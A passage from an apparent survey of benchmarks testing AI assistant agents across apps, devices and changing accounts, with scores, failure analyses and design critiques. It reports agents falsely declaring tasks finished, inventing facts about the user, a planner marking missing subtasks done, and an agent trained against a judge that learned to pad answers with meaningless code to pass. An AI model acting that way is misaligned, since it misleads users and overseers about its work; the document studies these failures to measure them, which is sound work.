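3. It opens Gringotts and notes the card's balance and credit limit.
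4. It searches the card's transactions to see which of these costs the balance already includes.
5. It compares the remaining costs with the credit that is left, and gives Michael an answer.

The fourth step is easy to skip, and skipping it can reverse the answer. Let $L$ be the credit limit, $B$ the balance and $c_i$ the cost of booking $i$. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the card has already paid for that booking and 0 if it hasn't. Ignoring any other spending and repayments, both trips fit on the card if

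$$\sum_i (1-x_i)\,c_i \le L - B.$$

Suppose, using made-up figures, that Michael's card has a $10,000 limit and a $6,700 balance, which leaves $3,300. The Jamaica trip costs $1,800 for the hotel and $450 for the flights, and the Barbados trip costs $2,100 for the hotel and $550 for the flights. An agent that adds up all four costs gets $4,900 and tells Michael he is $1,600 short. But if the balance already includes the Jamaica hotel and both sets of flights, he only has to pay another $2,100 for the Barbados hotel and has $1,200 to spare.

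An agent could also fail by opening only Gringotts, seeing a balance below the limit and answering yes. It might mistake a nightly rate for the price of the whole stay, or stop after the hotels and leave out the flights. One of the rubric's eight criteria requires the agent to read the flight costs in Dinoco, so an agent that skipped Dinoco would fail even if it reached the right conclusion.

Jang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a rubric score of 76.1% on the 25 reconciliation tasks, its lowest for any type of task. GPT-5.5 scored 57.7% and met every criterion on only six of them. On the 48 tasks that require changes in several applications, GPT-5.5's score fell to 32.5%, while Opus scored 76.6%, about the same as on reconciliation. In one of these tasks, Michael wants to revive a dormant fan club, so the agent has to read the group chat, look for recruits among his professional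 contacts, draft an invitation and put a watch party on the calendar.

### Scores by number of applications

The share of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved completely fell from 66% for tasks with one application to 36% for tasks with seven or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 46% to 14%. GPT-5.5 solved 4.5% of the tasks with seven or more applications, and the other three models solved none. The rubric scores, which give partial credit, show where the decline happens:

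| Model | 1 application (59 tasks) | 2–3 applications (72 tasks) | 4–6 applications (31 tasks) | 7 or more (22 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 67.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 69.9 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 32.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.2 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 44.8 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 28.3 |

The application counts include programs like the spreadsheet editor and the file manager, so one task can involve 19 applications even though the desktop has only 17 web apps. A task with seven applications may therefore depend on fewer than seven services, as this report uses the term.

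The last column covers only 22 tasks, with one run each. Opus completed eight of them (36%) and GPT-5.5 completed one (4.5%). With so few tasks, Opus's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 66%.

Opus's rubric score fell by fewer than eight points from tasks with one application to tasks with four to six. GPT-5.5's score fell by nearly half from tasks with two or three applications to tasks with four to six. On tasks with seven or more, it scored lower than Qwen 3.5 35B, a much weaker model that it beat by more than 20 points on tasks with one application. GPT-5.5's scores probably fell because it often stopped before opening every application, rather than because it was worse at operating them.

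GPT-5.5's score of 19.5% on the 22 broadest tasks is also probably out of date and much too low. On the July leaderboard that Yutori copied, its overall rubric score is 83.6%, up from 54.1% in the paper. The leaderboard has no breakdown by number of applications, but if the score on the broadest tasks had not changed, GPT-5.5 would have needed an average of about 92% on all the others, which is more than Opus scored on single-application tasks in the paper.

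### Why the runs failed

Jang and colleagues sorted failed criteria from all six models into five types:

| What went wrong | Failed criteria |
|---|---|
| The agent declared the task finished too early | 354 |
| It never opened a required application | 323 |
| It gave up after an error on the screen | 129 |
| It left a file or other output unfinished | 47 |
| It invented a fact about Michael | 31 |

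In one run, the agent visited nine applications but never opened TableFind, the restaurant app where it was supposed to make a reservation. In another, it searched the chats for plans for the Dundies, Michael's office awards, but never read the file in his Documents folder that lists the award categories.

The two largest groups of failures, finishing too early and skipping an application, are hard to separate. An agent that stops after nine of ten applications has done both, and Jang and colleagues note that the two often occur in the same run. Agents invented information much less often. Their main problem was not looking at all the records, so a harness that made them list the required applications and tick each one off might prevent many of these failures.

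The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini accounted for 235 of the 354 premature endings, while Opus accounted for only 28. Qwen 3.5 35B accounted for 55 of the 129 cases of giving up after an error, more than any other model.

These counts probably leave out most of the failures. Jang and colleagues say they classified every failed criterion, but the table has only 884 failures, while the rubric scores imply roughly 2,500 even without Qwen 3.5 9B, which scored zero on most tasks. The counts also depend on which models were tested. Jang and colleagues' project page has results from an earlier set of runs, with GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-5.5, in which skipped applications were more common than premature endings (578 cases against 532). These two problems cause most of the classified failures in both versions, but their order differs.

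The limit of 100 turns may also have caused some failures. In one run, Opus planned the Dundies ceremony across ten applications and met all nine criteria, but it needed 99 turns. The number of tasks Opus solved was still rising at the limit, so a higher limit might have improved its result on the broadest tasks. GPT-5.5's number had levelled off by about turn 60, so it would probably have gained little from more turns.

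### Removing services, adding them and making them disagree

*Claw-Anything* reports three experiments on tasks that span several services. In the first, removing the tools needed for these tasks lowered pass@1 from 24.0% to 0.0%.

Like the drop after the event log was removed, this result follows almost entirely from the test's design. If Michael's agent can't access the bank or the airline, it can't work out whether he can afford his trips, however capable it is. The 24.0% success rate is more informative, because the agent failed about three in four attempts even when it had every tool it needed.

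Removing one service at a time would show testers which services each task needs and whether the agent notices when one is missing. An agent that tells the user it can't see their card balance is much more useful than one that guesses.

In the second experiment, the agents had all the relevant tools, and their average score fell as tasks involved more services. This is better evidence that broad tasks are difficult, although it concerns the average score rather than the pass rate. In the third experiment, success rates dropped markedly as more of the stored records contradicted each other.

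Conflicts between sources may lower scores partly because some of the reference answers are debatable. A language model chose which sources each user should trust, so the more contradictions a task contains, the more likely an agent is to reach a reasonable conclusion that the checker rejects. Having people solve a sample of the tasks with the most conflicts would show how often this happens.

More services also mean more tools, which can cause problems even before the agent opens any records. *Claw-Anything* compares two ways of presenting the tools. In one, the model's standing instructions contain the full documentation for every candidate tool. In the other, they contain only short descriptions, and the agent has to request the documentation for the tools it wants. The table shows pass@1 for each.

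| Model | Full documentation | Short descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| GLM-5 | 29.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 22.7 | 10.0 |

Three of the four models lost between 12 and 17 points, although the tasks were no harder once the agent had found the right tools. A developer who connects an assistant to dozens of services may prefer short descriptions because the full documentation takes up much of the model's context, but these results suggest that short descriptions can substantially lower performance.

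A task's difficulty depends on which services it uses as well as how many. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which tests agents on simulated versions of real personal applications, found that email was the easiest single application for most models, while tools for managing and editing long documents were the hardest. Most models had their lowest accuracy on tasks that mixed arbitrary applications, and no model exceeded 50% overall.

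### Apple's results by sources and steps

Xiu and colleagues measure how much information the agent has to combine and how many actions it has to coordinate, but they don't break their results down by number of applications. Their benchmark has 2,413 scenarios about five invented people, with 27 tools for contacts, calendar, email, text messages, WhatsApp and phone calls. The histories are short, averaging 14 days, and contain only 622 records across all five people.

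Annotators rated the information each scenario requires as low, moderate or high. At the low level, the request contains everything the agent needs, as in "Set up an alarm at 6 a.m. tomorrow." At the moderate level, the agent needs something readily available in the user's records, such as the time of tomorrow's first meeting. At the high level, it has to combine several sources or infer something from past records, such as the user's usual waking time.

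The annotators rated the actions in a similar way. Low means a single action, moderate means two or three steps that depend on each other, and high means several coordinated or conditional actions, such as checking whether the user is free at 3 pm and, if so, scheduling a call.

The table shows average task-completion scores from a judge, not pass rates, and the maximum score is 1. All of these models are well behind the current frontier.

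| Model | Information: low | Moderate | High | Actions: low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Having to combine information lowered every model's score, but by very different amounts. Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.06 between the low and high levels, while Qwen3 30B's fell by 0.38.

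GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 30B did better on scenarios with two or three dependent actions than on those with one. Extra actions are unlikely to make a task easier, so the scenarios probably differ in other ways. Xiu and colleagues' counts of how often the ratings occur together support this, since the request contains all the necessary information in 39% of the scenarios with two or three actions, compared with 20% of those with one.

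At the high level, the mix has the opposite effect. Of the scenarios with the most complicated actions, 54% also contain several ambiguous references to people or things, such as "my last guest", compared with 8% of scenarios with a single action. Xiu and colleagues define their scales separately and call them orthogonal, meaning independent. But the scales don't vary independently across the scenarios, so the drop at the high level can't be attributed to the extra actions alone.

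They also scored how well agents found the right records and, separately, how well they filled in the details of an action, such as the time and guests for a calendar event. Opus 4.5 scored 0.93 for finding records and 0.85 for filling in details. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a wider gap, with scores of 0.85 and 0.63. This fits the most common failure in Claw-Anything, where agents found the relevant context but didn't act on it correctly. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, though, because the automatic checks compare open-ended text with an expected version, so a good message could lose points for its wording.

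Another 37 scenarios contain conflicting or mistaken information. GPT-4.1's completion score was 0.23 lower on these, but Opus 4.5's was only 0.03 lower. A strong model can apparently handle an occasional false premise in a small set of records, which makes it more likely that the difficulty in Claw-Anything comes from facing many conflicts at once or having to find them among so much other information.

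### Separating coordination from length

The decline in MyPCBench also reflects more than coordination, because tasks with more applications usually have more steps and more criteria. Looking up Michael's airline loyalty tier takes one application and has three criteria, while the question about his two trips takes three applications and has eight. Under all-or-nothing grading, extra criteria lower the pass rate even if the agent is just as likely to meet each one. They probably make the pass rate fall more steeply, but they can't fully explain the decline because the rubric scores fall too.

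The applications also differ in difficulty. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) found large differences between phone apps, including between apps that were new to the benchmark. Suppose one of Michael's 17 web apps is so badly designed that agents always fail in it. If tasks used these apps at random, the bad one would appear in about 6% of tasks with one app and 59% of tasks with ten. Scores would fall steeply with the number of apps even if agents had no trouble coordinating them.

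A controlled test would keep the errand the same and change only where the information is. For Michael's trips, one version could put the hotel prices, flight prices and card balance on separate pages of the bank's website. The other would spread them over Cheskepdia, Dinoco and Gringotts, as now. Both versions would need the same request, facts, criteria, tools and turn limit, the same amount of irrelevant data and roughly the same number of clicks. Testers would also have to try each application on its own first, so that they didn't mistake a difficult airline website for a coordination problem. After several runs of each version, any remaining gap between their results would be a fair estimate of how much working across services hurts the agent's performance.

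A third version could give the agent all the prices and the balance in the request. If it still got the answer wrong, the problem would be its reasoning about the card rather than its search for the figures. Neither MyPCBench nor Claw-Anything makes these comparisons. However, the uncorrected scores are more useful for deciding which errands to give an agent, because a real errand across seven applications includes all the extra steps.

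## Work that spans a phone, a computer and a home

An errand can also involve more than one device. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent for phones and computers, gives the example of turning photos of receipts into an expense spreadsheet. The agent has to pick out the receipts in the phone's gallery, move them to a desktop computer, rename them by date and build the spreadsheet there. This kind of work is common. *JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a diary study in which 37% of the recorded cases of multi-device use involved switching devices within a single task.

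An agent working across devices may have to tap on a phone's screen, type commands on a desktop, and send queries to a smart home that shows information only when queried. It has to carry facts and files from one device to the next. It also has to put the result in the right place, such as saving a spreadsheet on the computer where the user needs it.

### An errand with two phones, a desktop and a heater

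*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,140 tasks of this kind for Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated home with 11 types of appliance, such as lights and robot vacuum cleaners. A task can involve up to four devices, including two of the same type.

If there are $n$ devices, and $s_i^t$ is everything stored on device $i$ at step $t$, the joint state is

$$s^t = (s_1^t, \dots, s_n^t).$$

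At each step, the agent chooses a device $d_t$ and an action $a_t$ that the device accepts. When the run ends, a checker tests the task's conditions across all the devices. The task counts as a success only if every condition holds, and a separate score gives the share that hold.

Some of the hardest tasks require a phone note, a file on the desktop and a scheduled action in the home. Here is one with made-up details. A user wants the house warm when she gets back, a record of the plan on her desktop, and a note about it on her partner's phone. A sound run might go like this:

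1. The agent opens the calendar on her phone and finds that she gets home at 18:30.
2. It reads a file on the desktop that sets the heating rule: 21 degrees, starting half an hour before anyone arrives.
3. It asks the home which heaters exist, what they can do and what is already scheduled.
4. It schedules the living-room heater for 18:00 at 21 degrees.
5. It saves the time and temperature in a file on the desktop.
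6. It writes the note on the partner's phone.
7. It reopens the note and the file, queries the schedule again, and declares the task finished.

If the checker tests one condition for each result, an agent that did everything else correctly but left the note on the user's own phone would score two thirds and fail. An agent that read the calendar and the heating rule and then got stuck would score zero, because the checker tests only results.

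### Five systems, about one success in eight

Li and colleagues ran five systems on a fixed selection of tasks. Four were models that chose every action themselves. The fifth, UFO³, used GPT-5.5 with a planner that splits the work among the devices.

| System | Tasks completed | Average score | Ran out of budget | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO³ with GPT-5.5 | 12.5% | 0.212 | 38.5% | 278,000 |
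| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 0.262 | 22.0% | 413,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 0.252 | 33.5% | 406,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 0.213 | 35.0% | 561,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 0.201 | 56.0% | 606,000 |

The paper doesn't state how many tasks are in the selection, but every rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, so the number is almost certainly 200. If so, UFO³ completed 25 and Qwen3.7-Plus completed 19, which is too small a difference to rank them.

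None of the five systems completed a task that joined a phone, a desktop and the home. Li and colleagues also don't report how many of these tasks there were. If there were only ten, a system with a 12% chance of completing each would fail all of them more than a quarter of the time, though all five systems would be less likely to do so. Li and colleagues warn against attributing these failures to coordination alone, since some runs failed on ordinary problems like finding the right button.

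There is no human score for comparison either, so it is unclear how many of the 200 tasks a careful person would pass.

### How the failed runs ended

In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task finished when it wasn't. The other 41.7% ran out of steps or time. Premature endings were also the most common type of failure in MyPCBench, where the agent worked on only one computer.

Li and colleagues assigned each failed run one main cause, based on the earliest serious mistake. They report the causes separately for the two kinds of ending; the table shows them instead as rounded shares of all failed runs.

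| Ending | Main cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Out of budget | Never obtained the information it needed | 19% |
| Out of budget | Couldn't make the change on the target device | 15% |
| Out of budget | Didn't recover from an error message | 9% |
| False declaration | Produced a file, record or setting with the wrong content | 26% |
| False declaration | Left conditions unmet on at least two devices | 15% |
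| False declaration | Skipped a subgoal, used the wrong device or folder, or didn't check that the result was saved | 17% |

Most of these mistakes can happen on a single device. For example, an agent can keep searching a calendar without making progress or get stuck in a time picker. Using the wrong device or folder accounted for at most 11.0% of any system's false declarations. Together with conditions left unmet on two or more devices, it accounts for at most about a fifth of all failures.

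The true share of coordination problems could be higher. If the desktop file gives the time as 18:30 instead of 18:00, the agent may have mixed up two facts while carrying them between devices, but the run would still count as wrong content.

About 28.7% of the failed runs met at least one condition. The remaining 71% met none, so the typical failed run was not nearly complete. Some of those agents had probably found useful information, which the checker doesn't count.

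The checkers may also be too strict in places. Content errors include a JSON file (a common format for structured data) with wrongly nested fields, which might not matter to a user who only wants a readable record. Li and colleagues tested some of the checkers with missing and wrong results, while Claw-Anything's trial runs included no such tests. But they don't report having people regrade the agents' failed runs, which would have shown how often the checkers rejected a reasonable result.

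### Why the planner gained so little

*UFO3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system whose planner turns a request into a graph of subtasks, with arrows showing which subtasks need the results of others. In the heating errand, the system could read the calendar and the heating rule at the same time, but would have to finish both before scheduling the heater. The planner gives each subtask to an agent on a suitable device and revises the graph as results arrive.

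On its developers' own benchmark, UFO³ completed 70.9% of 55 tasks and took 31% less time than when it ran the subtasks one after another. But that benchmark used one Windows computer and four Linux machines, with no phone, and most of its tasks were technical jobs suited to the command line, such as collecting logs and managing software containers. UFO³ completed all the data-processing subtasks but only 64.2% of those in the browsing category, and the developers list file transfers and graphical interfaces among the sources of error.

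On DevicesWorld, the planner completed one more of the 200 tasks than GPT-5.5 alone. It used about a third fewer tokens, but its average run took 11.5 minutes instead of 7.9.

A planner can assign the task of reading a calendar, but it doesn't make the phone's agent any better at reading it. In 51.9% of UFO³'s out-of-budget runs, the main problem was obtaining information from a source device. The planning layer also created new ways to lose subgoals and information. UFO³ left out a required subgoal in 20.4% of its false declarations, the highest share of any system. Sometimes the planner never created the subtask, and sometimes it marked a subtask as done after the device's agent had reported that the result didn't exist. Exact values could also get lost when one agent paraphrased them for another. For example, "Heat the house before she arrives" leaves out the arrival time needed to schedule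 the heater.

UFO³ also had different prompts, a different record of past steps and an adapter to translate its actions, so this isn't a controlled test of planning. DevicesWorld accepts only one action on one device at a time, which probably removed most of the benefit of parallel work.

### What the phone's screen does to scores

*Claw-Anything* has 150 tasks that need only the command line and 50 that also require the agent to use an Android phone through its screen. The table shows pass@1 for both groups.

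| Model | Command line only | Command line and phone screen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.9 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0 | 9.3 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 perform equally well on the command line, but GPT-5.5 passed more than twice as many attempts on the mixed tasks (26 of 150, compared with 11). Qwen3.6-27B is far behind both on the command line but did about as well as GPT-5.5 when tasks involved the phone. The models that are best at finding and combining records therefore lost their lead, which suggests that skill with phone screens matters more than working out which facts to carry where, although the two groups of tasks contain different errands.

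*Claw-Anything* reports that removing access to the phone's screen lowered pass@1 from 16.0% to 2.0% on tasks that needed the screen. As with the removal of the event log, the drop is mostly due to the choice of tasks, so the low score with full access is better evidence of ability.

### Weak coordination or weak screen control?

Scores on single phones help distinguish these explanations. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, had Opus 4.7 operate an Android phone entirely by typed commands, without seeing the screen. It completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld and 51.9% in MobileWorld, a harder phone benchmark in which most tasks involve several apps. So Opus 4.7, which passed only 7.3% of Claw-Anything's mixed attempts, can handle many phone tasks when it gets text instead of pictures.

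An agent could in principle complete 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 101 of the 117 from MobileWorld using only typed commands. The exceptions mostly involve actions such as reading a photographed receipt, drawing by hand or recording sound. Typed commands may be less useful on an ordinary phone, which doesn't normally let agents query app databases directly, as they could in these tests.

Screen control has improved too. Recent agents complete more than 90% of AndroidWorld's tasks, according to Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who introduced MobileWorld. That figure probably overstates the agents' ability. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) gave 11 agents equivalent tasks in unfamiliar apps, and their average success rate fell from 38.7% to 27.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also tested in DevicesWorld, lost 29.0 points on the tasks that came from AndroidWorld.

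JarvisGUI comes closest to a direct comparison because it builds larger tasks by joining simple ones. Its agents use Android, Windows and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A planning model chooses the device and the action, and a smaller model finds the right spot on the screen. These are the results for the best of the six smaller models, HOLO2:

| Type of task | Whole tasks completed | Subtasks completed |
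|---|---|---|
| One simple task on one device | 42.4% | – |
| Linked subtasks on one device | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Unrelated subtasks on several devices | 6.0% | 26.0% |
| Linked subtasks across several devices | 2.0% | 10.6% |

Spreading unrelated subtasks over several devices hardly changed the share completed, but that share fell sharply when a result from one device had to reach another. In one failed run, the agent opened a browser on the desktop to upload a file, never uploaded it, and then looked for it on the phone.

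This is the best evidence that carrying things between devices is difficult in itself, but linked tasks across devices also involve extra screen work. To move a file, the agent has to log in to a network drive through a browser, upload the file and download it again, which takes many clicks. Even on one device, success was close to zero for tasks with four or more subtasks.

With a stronger planner, Kimi K2.6, HOLO2 succeeded on 48.3% of single simple tasks, up from 42.4%, but it still completed only one of the 50 linked tasks across devices. All of these models are well behind the current frontier.

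DevicesWorld has no single-device tests to compare with its multi-device errands. Useful tests would run each part of an errand separately and give the agent the facts it needs from the other devices. In the heating errand, for example, the test would give the agent "18:00, 21 degrees" and ask it only to schedule the heater. If the agent could do every part separately but not the whole errand, its difficulty would be in coordinating the parts.

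### Fifty steps and ten steps of text

DevicesWorld tasks can involve four devices, but every run stops after 50 steps, half of MyPCBench's limit. Step limits were already a problem in *CRAB* (2024), an early cross-device benchmark with an Ubuntu desktop and an Android phone. Its runs most often ended because they reached the step limit, particularly in cross-platform tasks.

A higher limit would help some systems more than others. GPT-5.5 hit the limit on 22.0% of DevicesWorld's tasks, so it would have reached only 34% even if all of those runs had succeeded. Under the same generous assumption, Qwen3.7-Plus would have reached 65.5%. The real gains would be much smaller if, as Li and colleagues argue, most of these agents were repeating searches that had already failed. They didn't test this by raising the limit, which would have been a simple ablation.

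The record of past steps may be a more serious limitation. The four systems without a planner received the request, the current screens, the result of the last action and the text of the previous ten steps. If the agent reads "18:30" in the calendar at step 4 and is still working on the heater at step 16, the time is no longer in its record unless the model has repeated it since or saved it somewhere.

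Li and colleagues recommend that agents keep a list of the facts they have found, the source of each fact and the work left to do. A harness could keep this list for the model, or keep all the text, as MyPCBench's harness does. Some of the apparent coordination failures might then disappear without any change to the model.

### A phone and a desktop on one screen

Newer models do much better on a different cross-device test. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 workflows that pair an Ubuntu or Windows desktop with an Android phone. The agent might edit a file on the phone, move it to the desktop, use it in a document there and send a result back. Each workflow allows 300 to 650 steps, and a checker inspects the final state.

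OS-Omni also has 48 tasks for each single platform, which makes a rough check for coordination problems possible. If a workflow were just one phone task and one desktop task, and success on each were independent, the expected success rate would be

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx p_{\text{phone}} \times p_{\text{desktop}}.$$

The table uses the average of the Ubuntu and Windows scores for the desktop.

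| | Phone | Desktop | Expected on both | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.3% | 74.0% | 60% | 83.3% (10 of 12) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.1% | 78.2% | 60% | 58.3% (7 of 12) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.7% | 77.1% | 51% | 50.0% (6 of 12) |
| People | 72.6% | 76.5% | 56% | 83.3% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini did about as well as their single-device scores predict, and Opus 5.5 did better, matching the human success rate. These results show no sign that combining devices causes a large extra drop in success. But people also did much better than predicted, so the parts of these workflows may be easier than the single-device tasks. That could hide a moderate drop for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini. With 12 workflows, Opus 5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

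The agents managed this with only their three most recent steps and screenshots, a shorter record than in DevicesWorld. A short record therefore doesn't rule out success, at least for a strong model with enough steps to go back and look again.

OS-Omni shows the phone in a window on the desktop, which makes the job easier because the agent can use the same mouse and keyboard actions for both devices. OS-Omni also has no smart home, so its results don't show whether newer models could complete the tasks across a phone, computer and home that every system failed in DevicesWorld.

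Success also depends on which phone and computer the user has. Opus 5.5 completed 41.7% of the iPhone tasks and 54.2% of the Mac tasks, while people completed more than 75% of each. OS-Omni has no workflows that combine an iPhone with a Mac, but multiplying Opus 5.5's two rates gives a predicted success rate of about 23%.

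## Accounts that change during the task and needs the user never states

Most of the tests so far freeze the user's accounts and give the agent an explicit request, which leaves out two parts of an assistant's job. An assistant has to react to news that arrives while it works, such as a message from Pam saying that Jim has already paid her back. It also has to act on needs nobody has mentioned, for example by warning Michael that a new meeting clashes with his flight to Jamaica.

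### How Gaia2 schedules events

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone whose contents change while the agent works. The phone has 12 apps, including email, chats, a calendar, shopping and cabs. People wrote 800 of the 1,120 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities. The two most relevant here are "Adaptability" (adjusting a plan when circumstances change) and "Time" (acting at the right moment). The other 320 scenarios reuse 160 of the originals twice, once with added noise and once with other agents operating the apps.

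Each scenario is a graph of events, with arrows showing which events must happen before others. An event can happen at a fixed time or a set time after another event, such as a friend's reply one minute after the agent's message. Some events also depend on a condition, so a ride can be cancelled only if the agent has booked one.

In one Time scenario, the user wants the agent to message the colleagues he is meeting today and ask who will order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. A sound run might go like this:

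1. The agent finds today's meetings in the calendar and messages each colleague.
2. It calls a tool that pauses until the next notification or for a set time. The simulation then jumps ahead to the next event, so a long wait costs the testers very little.
3. If a colleague offers to order the cab, the harness adds a notification to the model's context before its next step, and the agent leaves the cab to that colleague.
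4. If three minutes pass without a reply, the agent orders the cab.

The simulated clock keeps running while the model chooses its next step. If that takes 40 seconds, 40 seconds pass in the simulation, and a reply can arrive before the model has finished.

By default, the agent gets alerts about new emails and messages, cancelled orders, and calendar changes made by other people, but not about new stock in the shop. If its job is to buy a pair of running shoes as soon as they become available, it has to keep checking the shop.

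The scheduling seems reliable. *SCLATE* (2026) rebuilt Gaia2 on another platform, compared the two versions on 50 scenarios, and found that every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its planned time.

### Five seconds early or 25 seconds late

Suppose an action should follow an earlier event at time $t_0$ after a delay $d$. If the agent acts at time $t$, it meets the deadline when

$$-5 \le t-(t_0+d) \le 25,$$

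with all times in seconds. The cab order therefore has to come between 2:55 and 3:25 after the messages. Annotators treat "immediately" as a two-second delay, which gives the agent up to 27 seconds after the trigger.

Gaia2 also compares every change the agent makes with a reference list of necessary changes, but doesn't limit how much the agent reads. Details such as which email it replies to must match exactly, while a judge model decides whether the wording of a message is close enough. On 450 hand-graded runs, this method agreed with the human verdict 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a judge that assessed everything at once. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of the judge, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless code, which the judge accepted, so they added a check on style.

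The table shows pass@1 for some of the models. The words in brackets are GPT-5's levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Long series of changes | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's scores on everything in this table except the Time scenarios. When the researchers stopped counting the time models spent generating text, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on those scenarios, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore explains about a third of GPT-5 (high)'s failures on them. It failed the rest even when generation time didn't count.

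Letting the model make several tool calls at once didn't help much either. It saved GPT-5 (low) an average of 207 seconds per Time scenario, but its pass rate fell from 2.3% to 1.0%.

These models all date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The trade-off between thinking longer and answering sooner probably remains. A Time score also depends on the speed of the provider's servers, so the same model could score higher on faster hardware.

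### What the Adaptability score includes

In one Adaptability scenario, the agent arranges for the user to view a property with her friend Kaida, and has to update the arrangements if Kaida replies to suggest another property or time. The Adaptability scenarios test something narrower than adapting to any change, because the user mentions in advance what might change, and the change always results from something the agent did, such as messaging Kaida. Changes unrelated to the agent's actions appear mainly in the Time scenarios and among the distractions.

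The score also includes failures from before anything changed. Gaia2 checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and stops the run if it finds a mistake, so an agent that books the wrong viewing never receives Kaida's reply. GPT-5 (high) failed about 60% of these scenarios, but some of those failures may have been ordinary errors made before the change. Reporting the pass rate only for runs that reached the change would show how well agents adapt.

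In the noise experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 31.2% of a smaller set of scenarios without noise, 23.8% at the default noise level and 8.1% at the highest. The noise combines irrelevant messages with tools that fail at random, so the drop can't be attributed to the messages alone.

### Changes between working days

*ClawMark*, by Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), changes the accounts overnight between simulated working days. Its 100 tasks each last two to six of these days and use email, a calendar, files, a spreadsheet and a knowledge base (a shared collection of notes and records). Most are professional jobs in areas like insurance, research and human resources. Only seven are for an executive assistant, the role closest to a personal assistant.

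Each day starts with a message that may announce some of the changes to the accounts, but 47% of changes in an average task are unannounced. In one task, the agent spends six days on a company's ¥1.2 million claim for fire damage. On Wednesday, a warehouse sensor log appears, the figures in the rate table change, and the access log gains an entry, all without notice. An agent that relies on the rates it read the day before could get the payout wrong.

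Nothing else changes during the day, so a careful agent can catch every update by rereading its sources each morning. ClawMark therefore tests whether the agent rechecks its sources, but not how quickly it reacts to changes.

The benchmark grades tasks with 1,537 checkers and no judge model. Its weighted score gives partial credit, as MyPCBench's rubric score does, while full success requires passing every checker for a task, 15 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted score, 75.8, but fully completed only 14.0% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed the most tasks, 20.0%, with a weighted score of 74.6. The two Claude models are roughly tied on the weighted score, since most models had one run per task and repeated runs of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 varied by one to three points.

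On the 73 tasks that last exactly three days, six of the seven models did worse on the second day, after the first outside changes:

| Model | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.7 | 57.9 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the drop in second-day scores to the changes, but the second day also has different work and different checkers. Mistakes from the first day also carry over, because the task continues even if the agent got that day wrong. A fairer test would repeat the same second day but announce every silent change in the morning message. If scores recovered, the agent's problem would be noticing the changes.

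There is some more direct evidence that agents miss silent changes. Models failed 56.5% of the checks for these changes, compared with 31.6% of all checks, though this category contains only about 45 of the 1,537 checkers. They failed a similar share, 53.6%, of the checks on whether they had saved their results in the right service.

### Needs that the user leaves out

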